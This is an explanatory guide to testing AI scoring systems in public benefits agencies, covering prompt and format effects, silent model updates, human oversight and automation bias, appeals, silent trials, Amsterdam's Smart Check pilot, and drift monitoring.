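Suppose the agency builds a system around a general-purpose language model. It writes the model's instructions, supplies the benefit rules, asks it for a score from 0 to 100 and chooses a cut-off. The model's provider did not test the model with the agency's instructions, documents and cut-off, even if it published excellent test results.

Roy and colleagues measured how much such choices matter. They created 210 résumés for 14 jobs by removing required qualifications or adding preferred ones, so they knew which version of each résumé should do better. Fifteen specialists reviewed the material and, on average, agreed with the intended order 81% of the time. The four models then judged the résumés in six ways, including yes-or-no shortlisting, a score out of 100 and a choice between two candidates, for a total of 16,800 evaluations.

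When comparing two candidates, all four models chose the stronger one more often if it was listed second, and two chose it less than half the time if it was listed first. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, also found an order effect in 40,726 requests to five models about hiring, lending and triage, but there the candidate listed first had the advantage. That order effect was as large as any demographic effect they measured.

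Cut-off scores did not transfer between models. The score that best matched a model's own yes-or-no answers was 53 for one model, 56 for another and 73 for the other two, so an agency that changed models but kept its old cut-off could flag a very different number of people. The form of the question also mattered. One model's average score for a software engineer's résumé fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when three required qualifications were missing, but the model still shortlisted that résumé every time it gave a yes-or-no answer. The résumés were artificial and nobody was hired, so the study cannot show which method would select the best employees.

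The required answer format can also change a safety result. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health service on 60 case descriptions, each in 16 versions. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, the service advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. Those 64 responses came from only four descriptions of two conditions, and 28 of the 33 errors concerned asthma.

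Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 case descriptions to six general-purpose models. On the four emergency cases, the models' advice was not urgent enough in 17% of responses to the original exam-style prompt. When the cases were reworded as patients' messages, the figure was 50% for free-text answers and 21% for single-letter answers. Part of the gap came from the scoring, which placed same-day care in the 24-to-48-hour category. Every free-text answer counted as an error had recommended same-day care. A hospital that adds its own instructions to one of these models cannot tell from the published figures which error rate to expect, so it has to test the finished system.

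### Silent updates

A provider can also change its model after the agency has tested it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses its title to mean undisclosed changes that materially affect how a system behaves. The provider may have altered the model itself, its hidden instructions, its safety filters or the rules that determine which model answers a request. The paper examined the public documents of nine providers and found none that let an outsider verify that the model in use was the one in the published safety tests. DeepSeek kept a single model name through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

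The providers may keep better records internally, but their customers cannot rely on them because they cannot see them. The hosting company Replicate does better by identifying each version with a code calculated from its contents and keeping old versions available.

Updating a model can invalidate earlier test results for discrimination as well as accuracy. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on 24,024 paired job postings each and found that the direction of racial bias reversed between model generations. An agency that corrected last year's model for bias against one group could therefore be disadvantaging another group with this year's model.

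Smaller changes can also cause problems. In a small manual comparison, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that some models added explanations when told to return only code. If the agency's software needed a number and received a paragraph, it might not record a flag. In the same comparison, code from one model passed every test one day and failed one test the next, possibly because of an unannounced update or the model's normal randomness.

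The agency should use a fixed, dated version of the model if the provider offers one, and the contract should require notice of changes. It should also keep a private set of cases to rerun after every change, including changes to its own instructions. If the model and the instructions change together, *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends testing each change separately before testing the combination. Otherwise the agency may not know which change to reverse.

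### Auditing how the parts fit together

A system integration audit examines how the parts of a system connect to each other and to the system's surroundings. Aviation has used such audits since the 1960s. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reports that they are much less developed in AI. The paper is a scoping review, which maps the research on a topic without pooling its results.

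Davis and colleagues searched six databases in November 2024 for work on AI audits and added documents from their own collection, for a total of 4,259. They kept the 58 that examined interactions beyond the model itself. These covered three kinds of connection:

- between components, such as the application form and the scoring model;
- between the system and its environment, such as the flag and the caseworker who reads it;
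- between AI systems, such as a language model that summarises letters for the scoring model.

Of the 58 documents, 38 (65.5%) proposed an audit method rather than applying an existing one. Only 17 (29.3%) covered general-purpose, generative or multimodal systems (multimodal systems handle several types of data, such as text and images). Most (69.0%) assessed technical performance, but few assessed qualities specific to integration. Six (10.3%) checked whether the connected parts work together (compatibility), five (8.6%) whether each part has everything it needs (completeness), and four (6.9%) who has authority over decisions where parts connect (oversight). Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard, and more than half did not identify the auditor.

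The search is two years old, and coverage of general-purpose systems has probably grown since. It also missed some work by companies and community groups because it relied mainly on academic databases. Even so, a buyer who is offered an "integration audit" should ask which connections the auditor will test, since there is no common method.

### One blank field

Suppose the agency drops the question about how many months the applicant has lived at their current address from its application form. The company's original scoring model still requires that number as an input. The software fills the blank with a zero, so every applicant appears to have just moved house. The system keeps running and producing scores.

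To find out which decisions change, the tester copies the 10,000 test applications, deletes the answer from each copy and scores both sets. The cut-off stays at the higher setting, which produced 700 flags in the original test. The tester then compares the decision on each application with the decision on its copy.

| | Serious error | No serious error |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged both times | 285 | 310 |
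| Flagged only with the answer filled in | 25 | 80 |
| Flagged only with the answer blank | 20 | 200 |
| Not flagged either time | 170 | 8,910 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 |

*RADE* (2026), a framework for managing language-model systems, measures this kind of change as the share of cases whose outcome differs between two versions:

D = (25 + 80 + 20 + 200) / 10,000 = 3.25%

The number of flags rises by 115, from 700 to 815, but 325 applications have a different outcome, so comparing only the totals would hide most of the change. A changed outcome can be an improvement, as it is for the 80 applicants in the second row, who avoid a needless investigation. D also doesn't count changes that leave the outcome the same, such as a different reason for a flag. With a language model, the tester would also have to allow for changes between repeated runs.

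The known answers show whether the changes do harm. Sensitivity barely moves, from 62% to 61%. The false-positive rate rises from 390 / 9,500 to 510 / 9,500, or from 4.1% to 5.4%, so the model now breaks the agency's 5% limit. Because both runs use the same files, the margin of error depends on the 280 correct applications whose status changed:

1.96 × √(80 + 200) / 9,500 = 0.3 points

The increase of 1.3 points is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance. Among the 57,000 applications a year without a serious error, about 1,200 would be newly flagged and 480 would no longer be flagged. In total, about 3,060 would lead to a needless investigation. If one in ten of the households investigated fell into arrears, as estimated earlier, the investigations would harm 306 households, just above the agency's ceiling of 300.

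The tester should next look at who the 200 newly flagged applicants are. If 90 of them belong to group B, which submits only a fifth of the applications, the new form has probably widened the existing gap between the groups. The tester should also try the model on a few hundred real applications made on the new form, because deleting an answer from old files does not show whether the new form changes how people answer the remaining questions.

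The company could replace the blank with an average value or retrain the model without that input, and the tester could compare both repairs on the same 10,000 files. The company could also put the question back on the form, which may be the cheapest repair.

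## Testing human oversight, notice and appeal

So far in the example, a caseworker has investigated every application that the model flagged. Suppose instead that a caseworker first reads each flagged application and can dismiss the flag before an investigation opens, and that applicants can appeal if the agency refuses their claim. If the agency relies on these safeguards to make up for the model's mistakes, it needs to know how many mistakes they catch.

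### What the rules ask for

Article 14 of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The provider either builds oversight measures into the system, identifies measures for the deployer to carry out, or does both. The people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
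- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case;
- stop the system safely.

Remote biometric identification has a stricter rule, under which two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The law may exempt the police and border authorities from this rule.

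The rules on the European Commission's *Article 26* page require the deployer to choose overseers who have competence, training, authority and support. A caseworker who needs a manager's permission to dismiss a flag arguably lacks the authority. Companies tend to offer an organisation chart as proof that they meet this requirement, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

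American agencies must train and assess the people who operate a high-impact system. Vought wants the training to be periodic and specific to the system. Agencies must also provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe to limit the harm when something goes wrong. The benefits agency's fail-safe could be a rule that payments continue whenever the scoring software is down. The agency can test this by switching the software off for a morning and counting the late payments.

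Neither set of rules specifies how many wrong recommendations an overseer has to catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check compliance. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that staff have been trained and warned about over-reliance, and that a stop button exists. In an empirical test, researchers measure whether staff notice wrong outputs and override them correctly.

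The checklist costs little, but an agency could tick every box even if its caseworkers approve every flag. An empirical test needs people who know how to run experiments, and its results may not apply to a different office. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test after software updates or staff changes. Langer and colleagues suggest using a test when a checklist gives no clear answer. The benefits agency can go further than this because it already has the most expensive part of a test, 1,000 flagged applications with known answers.

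### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. This bias leads to two kinds of error, according to earlier research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the system did not flag.

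The agency's review step can prevent only errors of commission. Reviewers never see unflagged applications, so they cannot catch the 150 serious errors that the model missed in the test. They can also dismiss correct flags by mistake, so the review can lower the system's sensitivity but not raise it.

Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, criticise the Act for making providers responsible for enabling overseers to stay aware of automation bias. The causes of the bias also include the system's design and the setting in which people use it. A software company can put a warning on the screen, but it cannot give a caseworker more than four minutes per file. Awareness is also hard to enforce, and a caseworker who knows about automation bias may still approve every flag.

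### What happened in experiments

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a large experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether professionals correct a discriminatory model. The researchers first had 528 "applicants" in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality among their inputs, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

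In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of the participants, 460 had no AI advice, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. They earned more if the applicants they chose had done well. The researchers told those with AI advice which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

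The professionals largely ignored the advice. Even when a model's recommendation clearly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair and generic models equally often. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the model.

The advice still changed who was successful. Professionals without AI favoured women. With a fair model this preference disappeared, and with a generic model it turned into discrimination against women. The generic models also led to discrimination against Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a model's advice, rather than automation bias. But the generic models' advice was biased in the same direction in every pair, so even a weak influence was enough to bias the overall result. An agency whose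 caseworkers often override the model therefore cannot assume that the overrides remove its bias.

The stakes were low, since the professionals earned about €5 on average and nobody got a real job or loan. Interviews with 13 of them also suggest that they put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, a problem that could be worse in a real workplace. The interviewees wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

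In another hiring experiment, summarised in *BiasLab* (2026), people followed biased advice much more closely. Without AI, participants selected candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. With recommendations from a racially biased model, they selected the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. The 90% is a maximum, so it is not directly comparable with the 55%. Still, the gap is wide enough that an agency should not use either figure to predict what its own caseworkers will do.

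People seem to leave AI errors uncorrected partly because correcting them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra work or if they viewed AI favourably. Caseworkers may likewise approve wrong flags if they can approve a flag with one click but have to write a paragraph to dismiss it.

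Wrong AI output can mislead experts too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI system showed them a wrong answer. It also cites a 2018 study of Kentucky judges, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their earlier habits. A test in the first month after launch may therefore be a poor guide to how people use the system in the second year.

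The evidence for automation bias is weaker, however, among people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who are paid by the task and had no stake in the result. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the other studies of that kind found a much weaker bias. Benefits caseworkers are experts on their own files, so the crowd-worker results may exaggerate the problem for them, unless their workload makes them hurry too.

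### Planting known mistakes

To test oversight directly, the tester mixes flagged applications whose correct answers are known into the caseworkers' normal work. The agency can take these from the applications flagged in the company's test. The tester removes the outcome of the old investigation from each file, updates the dates and adds a few files to each caseworker's queue every week. The tester records the decision on each planted file and how long it took.

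Caseworkers should know that the agency runs such tests, but not which files are planted. If they can recognise the files, they will probably read them more carefully than usual. Planted files should contain roughly the normal mix of correct and mistaken flags, because a caseworker who sees a long run of mistaken ones may start dismissing every flag. The software must keep planted files separate from the payment system so that tests don't affect anyone's payments.

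The tester needs to measure both the share of mistaken flags that caseworkers dismiss and the share of correct flags that they dismiss. The overall dismissal rate is a poor substitute because it can be the same for a caseworker who dismisses 30% of flags at random and one who reads carefully and dismisses mostly mistaken flags.

The time caseworkers spend on each file is useful supporting evidence. If a typical file has 12 pages and the median review takes 40 seconds, caseworkers cannot be reading the documents in full, even if their manual requires it.

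These rates do not isolate automation bias, because caseworkers would misjudge some of the wrongly flagged applications even without the flag. To measure the model's influence, the tester gives half of the caseworkers the same files without the flag or the score and asks whether each one needs an investigation. If they correctly dismiss 65% of the wrongly flagged applications, while colleagues who see the flag dismiss only 40%, the flag has reduced correct dismissals by 25 percentage points.

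The sample must include enough mistaken flags to estimate how often caseworkers dismiss them. If they dismiss 40 of 100, the margin of error is almost 10 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 takes about 370 mistaken flags. These should be divided among many caseworkers, since results from only two would mainly reflect how those two work.

The same test can compare ways of organising the review. According to *Trusting the Tool*, people are less likely to over-rely on AI if they have to make their own decision before seeing its recommendation. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. An explanation such as "the declared rent differs from the rent on the lease" lets a caseworker check two numbers, which is probably more useful than a chart of the model's inputs.

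### What the review adds

Suppose the test shows that caseworkers dismiss 40% of mistaken flags and 10% of correct ones. For the original 10,000 applications, the results would be:

1. Caseworkers dismiss 260 of the 650 mistaken flags, so 390 people still face a needless investigation.
2. They also dismiss 35 of the 350 correct flags, which leaves 315.
3. Sensitivity falls from 70% to 315 / 500, or 63%.
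4. The false-positive rate falls from 6.8% to 390 / 9,500, or 4.1%.

The system now meets both of the agency's limits, a false-positive rate of at most 5% and a sensitivity of at least 60%. The review prevents 260 needless investigations but causes the agency to miss 35 serious errors, a ratio of 7.4 to 1. The review is an improvement by the agency's standard, because the agency was willing to accept up to four needless investigations to find one more error.

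But the agency could get almost the same result without reviewers by using the higher cut-off score from the earlier test, which also led to 390 needless investigations and found 310 serious errors. The table compares the options by net benefit, the measure used in the accuracy tests (errors found, minus a quarter of the needless investigations). The last row assumes that caseworkers do equally well at the higher cut-off, which is optimistic because the remaining mistaken flags may look more convincing.

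| | Errors found | Needless investigations | Sensitivity | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower cut-off, no review | 350 | 650 | 70% | 187.5 |
| Lower cut-off, review | 315 | 390 | 63% | 217.5 |
| Higher cut-off, no review | 310 | 390 | 62% | 212.5 |
| Higher cut-off, review | 279 | 234 | 56% | 220.5 |

With 60,000 applications a year, caseworkers would review 6,000 flags at the lower cut-off. If each review takes ten minutes, they would spend 1,000 hours a year to find about 30 more errors than the higher cut-off would find by itself, a difference small enough that chance could explain it. Combining the higher cut-off with the review has the best net benefit but falls below the 60% minimum, so the agency would have to decide whether to keep that minimum.

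The average can also hide unequal treatment by the reviewers. In the earlier test, 420 of the mistaken flags were in group A and 230 in group B. Suppose caseworkers dismiss 193 of those in group A (46%) and 67 of those in group B (29%), again 260 in total. The false-positive rate falls from 5.5% to 3.0% in group A and from 12.1% to 8.6% in group B. Both groups are better off, but the gap between them widens in relative terms. Applicants in group B were 2.2 times as likely as those in group A to face a needless investigation before the review, and are 2.9 times as likely after it. Testing the model alone would not reveal this. The full report by Gaudeul and colleagues, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), recommends monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions for this kind of bias, asking staff to justify overrides and showing them data on their own performance.

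### Does oversight legitimise flawed tools?

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveyed 41 policies and found that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green thinks the evidence is against that assumption.

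A government may hesitate to adopt a tool that is often wrong, but Green argues that the promise of human review makes the tool seem acceptable and discourages officials from asking whether they should use it at all. When reviewers miss most of the mistakes, the harm continues, and the blame falls on the caseworker who approved the decision rather than on the vendor or the officials who bought the tool. Green proposes institutional oversight instead, which would require an agency to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its proposed form of human review works. The public would also have a say before the agency could go ahead.

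The studies of experts doing their own work suggest that Green's view of human ability may be too pessimistic. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* adds that British child welfare specialists have corrected wrong algorithmic advice. But it also describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Working conditions matter too. Green told the *Financial Times* that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Hindi 2025, in *Green*).

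Others defend human oversight for reasons unrelated to catching errors. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, links it to accountability and empathy as well as to non-discrimination. An applicant who submitted a form late because of a funeral may reasonably want to explain this to a person who can understand. That is a good reason to keep a caseworker in the process, but it does not show that the caseworker makes an inaccurate model safe.

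Under Article 14, human oversight is meant to protect against risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, including accuracy, so a provider cannot lawfully substitute oversight for those requirements. Green's objection applies more directly to the Korean guidelines, under which substantive human review can take a system out of the high-impact category.

A 2023 policy brief from the German economic research institute ZEW proposes testing human oversight and not relying on it if it fails to prevent harm. This is close to Green's position, which also calls for evidence before adoption. The benefits example shows why testing matters. Caseworkers who dismiss 40% of mistaken flags help, but a vendor who described them as the safeguard against needless investigations would be leaving out the 60% they miss.

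### Notice and explanation

People cannot contest the use of a model if they do not know about it. Under Article 26, deployers of systems with a use listed in Annex III must tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them. Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. M-25-21 mentions notice to individuals only for pilot programmes, although other laws may require it.

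The EU also gives people a right to an explanation, summarised on the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The right covers decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people cannot challenge wrong decisions without such explanations.

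An agency can test its letters before sending them. It could give a draft to 100 recent applicants, including people who read the language poorly, and ask each of them whether software played a part, what the agency thinks is wrong, and how and by when they can object. If only 35 can name the deadline, the letter needs rewriting, even if a lawyer has confirmed that it states the deadline.

A test of an explanation also needs to check whether readers can use it, because they may find it clear and still be unable to do so. The tester could invent a case in which the agency has counted one salary twice, write the explanation that the agency's procedures would produce, and ask readers to find the mistake. They might find it if the letter lists the two amounts and their sources, but not if it mentions only "irregularities in your declared income".

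### What appeal figures can show

Vought requires access to timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". Agencies may adapt an existing appeals process and should avoid unnecessarily burdening the people who use it. An agency with such a process can easily calculate its reversal rate, the share of appeals that succeed, but the rate is hard to interpret.

Suppose the agency refuses 300 claims after investigations. Thirty people appeal and 18 win, so the reversal rate is 60%. If the appeal decisions were correct, the number of wrong refusals could be anything from 18 to 288, because the other 270 were not appealed. The error rate across all refusals may be lower than 60% because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. But there may be more than 18 wrong refusals, because some people give up, miss the deadline or don't understand the letter. This is the selective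 labels problem again, except that here the applicants' own choices determine which refusals are reviewed.

The agency can narrow the range by re-examining a random sample of the 270 refusals that nobody appealed. If it checks 90 and finds that 9 were wrong, it can estimate 27 wrong refusals among the 270. Adding the 18 corrected on appeal gives an estimated 45 wrong refusals among all 300, an error rate of about 15%, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 21%. Appeals therefore corrected an estimated 40% of the wrong refusals (18 of 45).

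The reversal rate would not show a decline in that protection. If a longer form cut the number of appeals from 30 to 10 and 6 of them succeeded, the rate would still be 60%, but only 13% of the wrongly refused people would get a correction. A manager who saw appeals fall by two-thirds might think the model had improved.

A low reversal rate is just as ambiguous. Appeal officers may rarely reverse decisions because the decisions are good, or because the officers defer to the same score as the caseworkers. The agency can find out which by giving the officers planted files, half of them without the score. Appeal figures can't show how many serious errors the model missed, because people who were overpaid have no reason to appeal.

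Individual appeals can still help locate a fault. If 12 of the 18 successful appeals came from people with several part-time jobs, the agency would have good reason to check how the model treats irregular income. It should also record how long each appeal takes, because an applicant who wins after ten weeks may already have lost the flat.

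## Limited release, monitoring and withdrawal

A model can pass every test on old applications and still do badly on new ones. The agency can limit the damage by releasing the model in stages. It first runs the model without acting on the results, then uses it on a small share of applications, and extends it to all applications only if both stages go well. After that, the agency has to keep checking the model and be able to switch it off.

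### Running the model silently

In a silent trial, the model scores live cases, but decision-makers do not see the scores. *STEP* (2026), a paper on silent trials in hospital pathology, specifies that the model stays frozen throughout. It cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries.

A silent trial can expose a failure before it harms anyone. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts whether an infant's kidney is obstructed. Its AUROC was 0.90 in development but 0.50, no better than chance, on live patients. The researchers found that the patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had shifted. After they corrected for this, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two separate sets of silent trial data.

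The benefits agency could also use a silent month to compare the model with its caseworkers. Suppose that, out of 5,000 applications, the model flags 500 and the caseworkers, who cannot see the flags, choose 500 to investigate. They agree on 200. The agency would normally never find out whether the 300 that only the model flagged contain errors, so it investigates a random 100 of them and keeps paying those applicants in the meantime. If 30 of those 100 contain a serious error, compared with 45 of the 300 that only the caseworkers chose, the error rate is twice as high among the model's extra picks (30% against 15%).

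But a silent trial cannot show how people will react to the flags. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) therefore warns that success in a silent trial does not by itself justify live use. Practical faults can also emerge only after release. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied a tool that shows colour-coded alerts to clinicians at Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic network. The team discovered only once the tool was live that slow systems were delaying the alerts.

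Penda kept the tool running silently for clinicians without access to it, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. A benefits agency with twenty offices could do the same by introducing the model in a few offices at a time, in random order. The offices still waiting would serve as the comparison group.

### Rules for pilots

M-25-21 exempts a pilot from the minimum safeguards if it is small, short and certified by the agency's chief AI officer. The agency must track each certification centrally and still apply the safeguards where practicable. People must be able to opt in and out where possible, with enough notice to make an informed choice. The memorandum sets no maximum number of people or months, so the officer has a lot of discretion over what counts as small and short.

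The EU's rules are stricter. *Article 60* of the EU AI Act covers real-world tests that a provider or prospective provider runs before the system goes on the market or into service. The provider must send a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, get its approval and register the test. According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60*, a compliance guide, the test counts as approved if the authority does not respond within 30 days, unless national law requires an express decision. The test may last up to six months and be extended once for six more, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs.

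Participants must give informed consent after learning about the test's purpose and possible inconvenience (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 61*). They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask for their data to be deleted, and the authorities can carry out unannounced inspections (RGPD, *Article 60*). Consent is a serious obstacle to testing a fraud model, because the test would include only applicants who agreed to extra scrutiny.

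Article 60 does not cover a pilot of a finished product. If the agency buys a model already on the market and tries it in one office, that is ordinary use, and the usual duties apply once the high-risk rules take effect.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a welfare model very similar to the one in the example, and did so more thoroughly than most governments do. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out the analysis, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) republishes an MIT Technology Review story about the project. Both draw on the same disclosures by the city.

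The city began designing Smart Check in 2019. The model scored each new welfare application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and sent those with a score above 0.56 for investigation. It did not use gender, nationality or age. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of them, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It expected to save €2.4 million a year.

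The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of those cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the labels were partly subjective.

For the first test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The city measured fairness by the share of each group that was wrongly flagged. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. The city also examined its caseworkers' choices, which few governments do, and found that caseworkers, unlike the model, wrongly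 flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

The data scientists corrected the model by reweighting the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among cases that had not deserved it, they did the reverse. This almost eliminated the gap between the two groups, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the correction had widened another gap the city had not examined, between full-time parents and everyone else.

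Some advisers doubted that better data could fix the project. In March 2022, the Participation Council, an advisory group that included welfare recipients, asked the city to stop the project. It argued that the model was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal treatment of migrants overall could still hide discrimination against migrant women.

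In 2023 the city ran a live pilot with nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants.

Lighthouse Reports thinks, plausibly, that the model flagged too many applicants because the cut-off was too low, as errors were far more common in the training data than among real applicants. Raising the cut-off would have been an easy remedy. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of all applicants. A 22% gap would then mean it wrongly flagged about 11% of women and 9% of men, a difference of 2 percentage points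 with a margin of error of 3 points. The true figures may differ, but a pilot of this size could not rule out chance.

It is also unclear how well the city could compare the model with its staff. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed the same applications, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced manual selection, which made a direct comparison impossible.

The project team wanted another twelve months. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the council that one with such bias would have been very difficult to justify. The city estimated the cost at €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

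Stopping seems right because, even if the bias was partly due to chance, the model had missed its main target. A silent run of the corrected model on 2023 applications might have shown the same problems before they affected anyone. But the city went back to a manual process that its own analysis had found biased, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias.

The public record is also out of date. The city's entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, marks the model as out of use but still describes it as fairer and more effective than staff. The entry was last changed in September 2025.

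### Drift and a simple alarm

Drift is a change over time in the data or conditions of use that makes earlier test results unreliable. A new benefit rule, a rise in unemployment or a redesigned form can cause it. A common way to detect drift is to plot a measure every month and investigate when it moves further than chance would explain.

At the lower cut-off score, the benefits model flags one application in ten. An agency that receives 10,000 applications a month, twice as many as in the earlier example, would therefore have about 1,000 flags, and 35% of them should contain a serious error. The standard error, a measure of how much that percentage varies by chance, is √(0.35 × 0.65 / 1,000), or 1.5 percentage points. The alarm goes off if precision falls more than three standard errors below its usual level:

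0.35 − 3 × √(0.35 × 0.65 / 1,000) = 0.305, or 30.5%

If nothing has changed, this alarm would go off by chance less than once in fifty years. If precision drops to 28%, the alarm has about a 96% chance of going off in the first month. A fall to 33% would take almost two years to detect on average. The agency can catch it sooner by also checking six months of flags together, with a higher limit of about 33.2%. An agency with only 500 flags a month needs a looser monthly limit of 28.6%, so it will notice problems later.

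The 35% precision is an estimate from 1,000 flags, with a margin of error of 3 points. The agency should recalculate it from the first months of live use, or it may get false alarms from a model that has not changed. It can calculate precision only after investigations finish.

The number of flags is available immediately and, with 10,000 applications, should stay between about 910 and 1,090. At the higher cut-off, the usual number is 700 and the upper limit is about 777, so this check would have caught the missing answer on the application form, which raised the number to 815.

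### What the alarm misses

The precision alarm uses only investigated cases, so it doesn't measure the serious errors the model fails to flag. Suppose a new kind of payslip leads 300 more applicants a month to misstate their income, and the model flags none of them. Its 1,000 flags still include 350 serious errors, so precision stays at 35%. But there are now 800 serious errors in total, so sensitivity falls from 70% to 44%, below the agency's 60% minimum.

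A small random check of unflagged applications would help. If the agency investigates 200 a month, it should normally find about three serious errors, but after the change it would find about ten.

An overall figure can also hide a decline in one group. In the earlier test, 280 of group A's 700 flags and 70 of group B's 300 flags were correct. If only 45 of group B's flags were correct and group A's results stayed the same, overall precision would be 32.5%, still above the limit. Group B's precision would be 15%, just below its limit of 16%, so the agency needs a separate chart for each group.

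Precision can fall even if the model's sensitivity and false-positive rate stay the same. If the share of applications with a serious error halved to 2.5%, for example, precision would be about 21%. The alarm should therefore start an investigation, not an automatic shutdown. The agency would still have to consider whether the model is worth using when about four in five of its flags are wrong.

Hospitals face the same problems, but the evidence on how well they monitor AI is scattered. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found the studies and their terminology so varied that its first task was to map them rather than pool their results.

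### Approving updates in advance

Developers usually correct drift by retraining the model, which then needs new tests. For medical devices, a significant change normally requires a new application to the regulator. This protects patients from untested updates, but it can keep a worse version in use while the manufacturer waits for a decision.

A predetermined change control plan is meant to solve this. Since 2022, American law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, to approve such a plan along with the device. The first part of the plan describes the planned changes. The second, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. After approval, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application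 if it follows the protocol. A change outside the plan may need separate approval.

The AI Act has a similar rule for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes that the provider specified in advance and that the first conformity assessment covered do not count as a substantial modification, so they do not require a new assessment.

A plan for the benefits model could allow the company to retrain it every six months on newly investigated applications, using the same inputs. Each new version would have to keep the false-positive rate at or below 5%, overall and in each group, and find at least 60% of serious errors in a fresh random sample. The plan would not cover adding applicants' bank records as an input.

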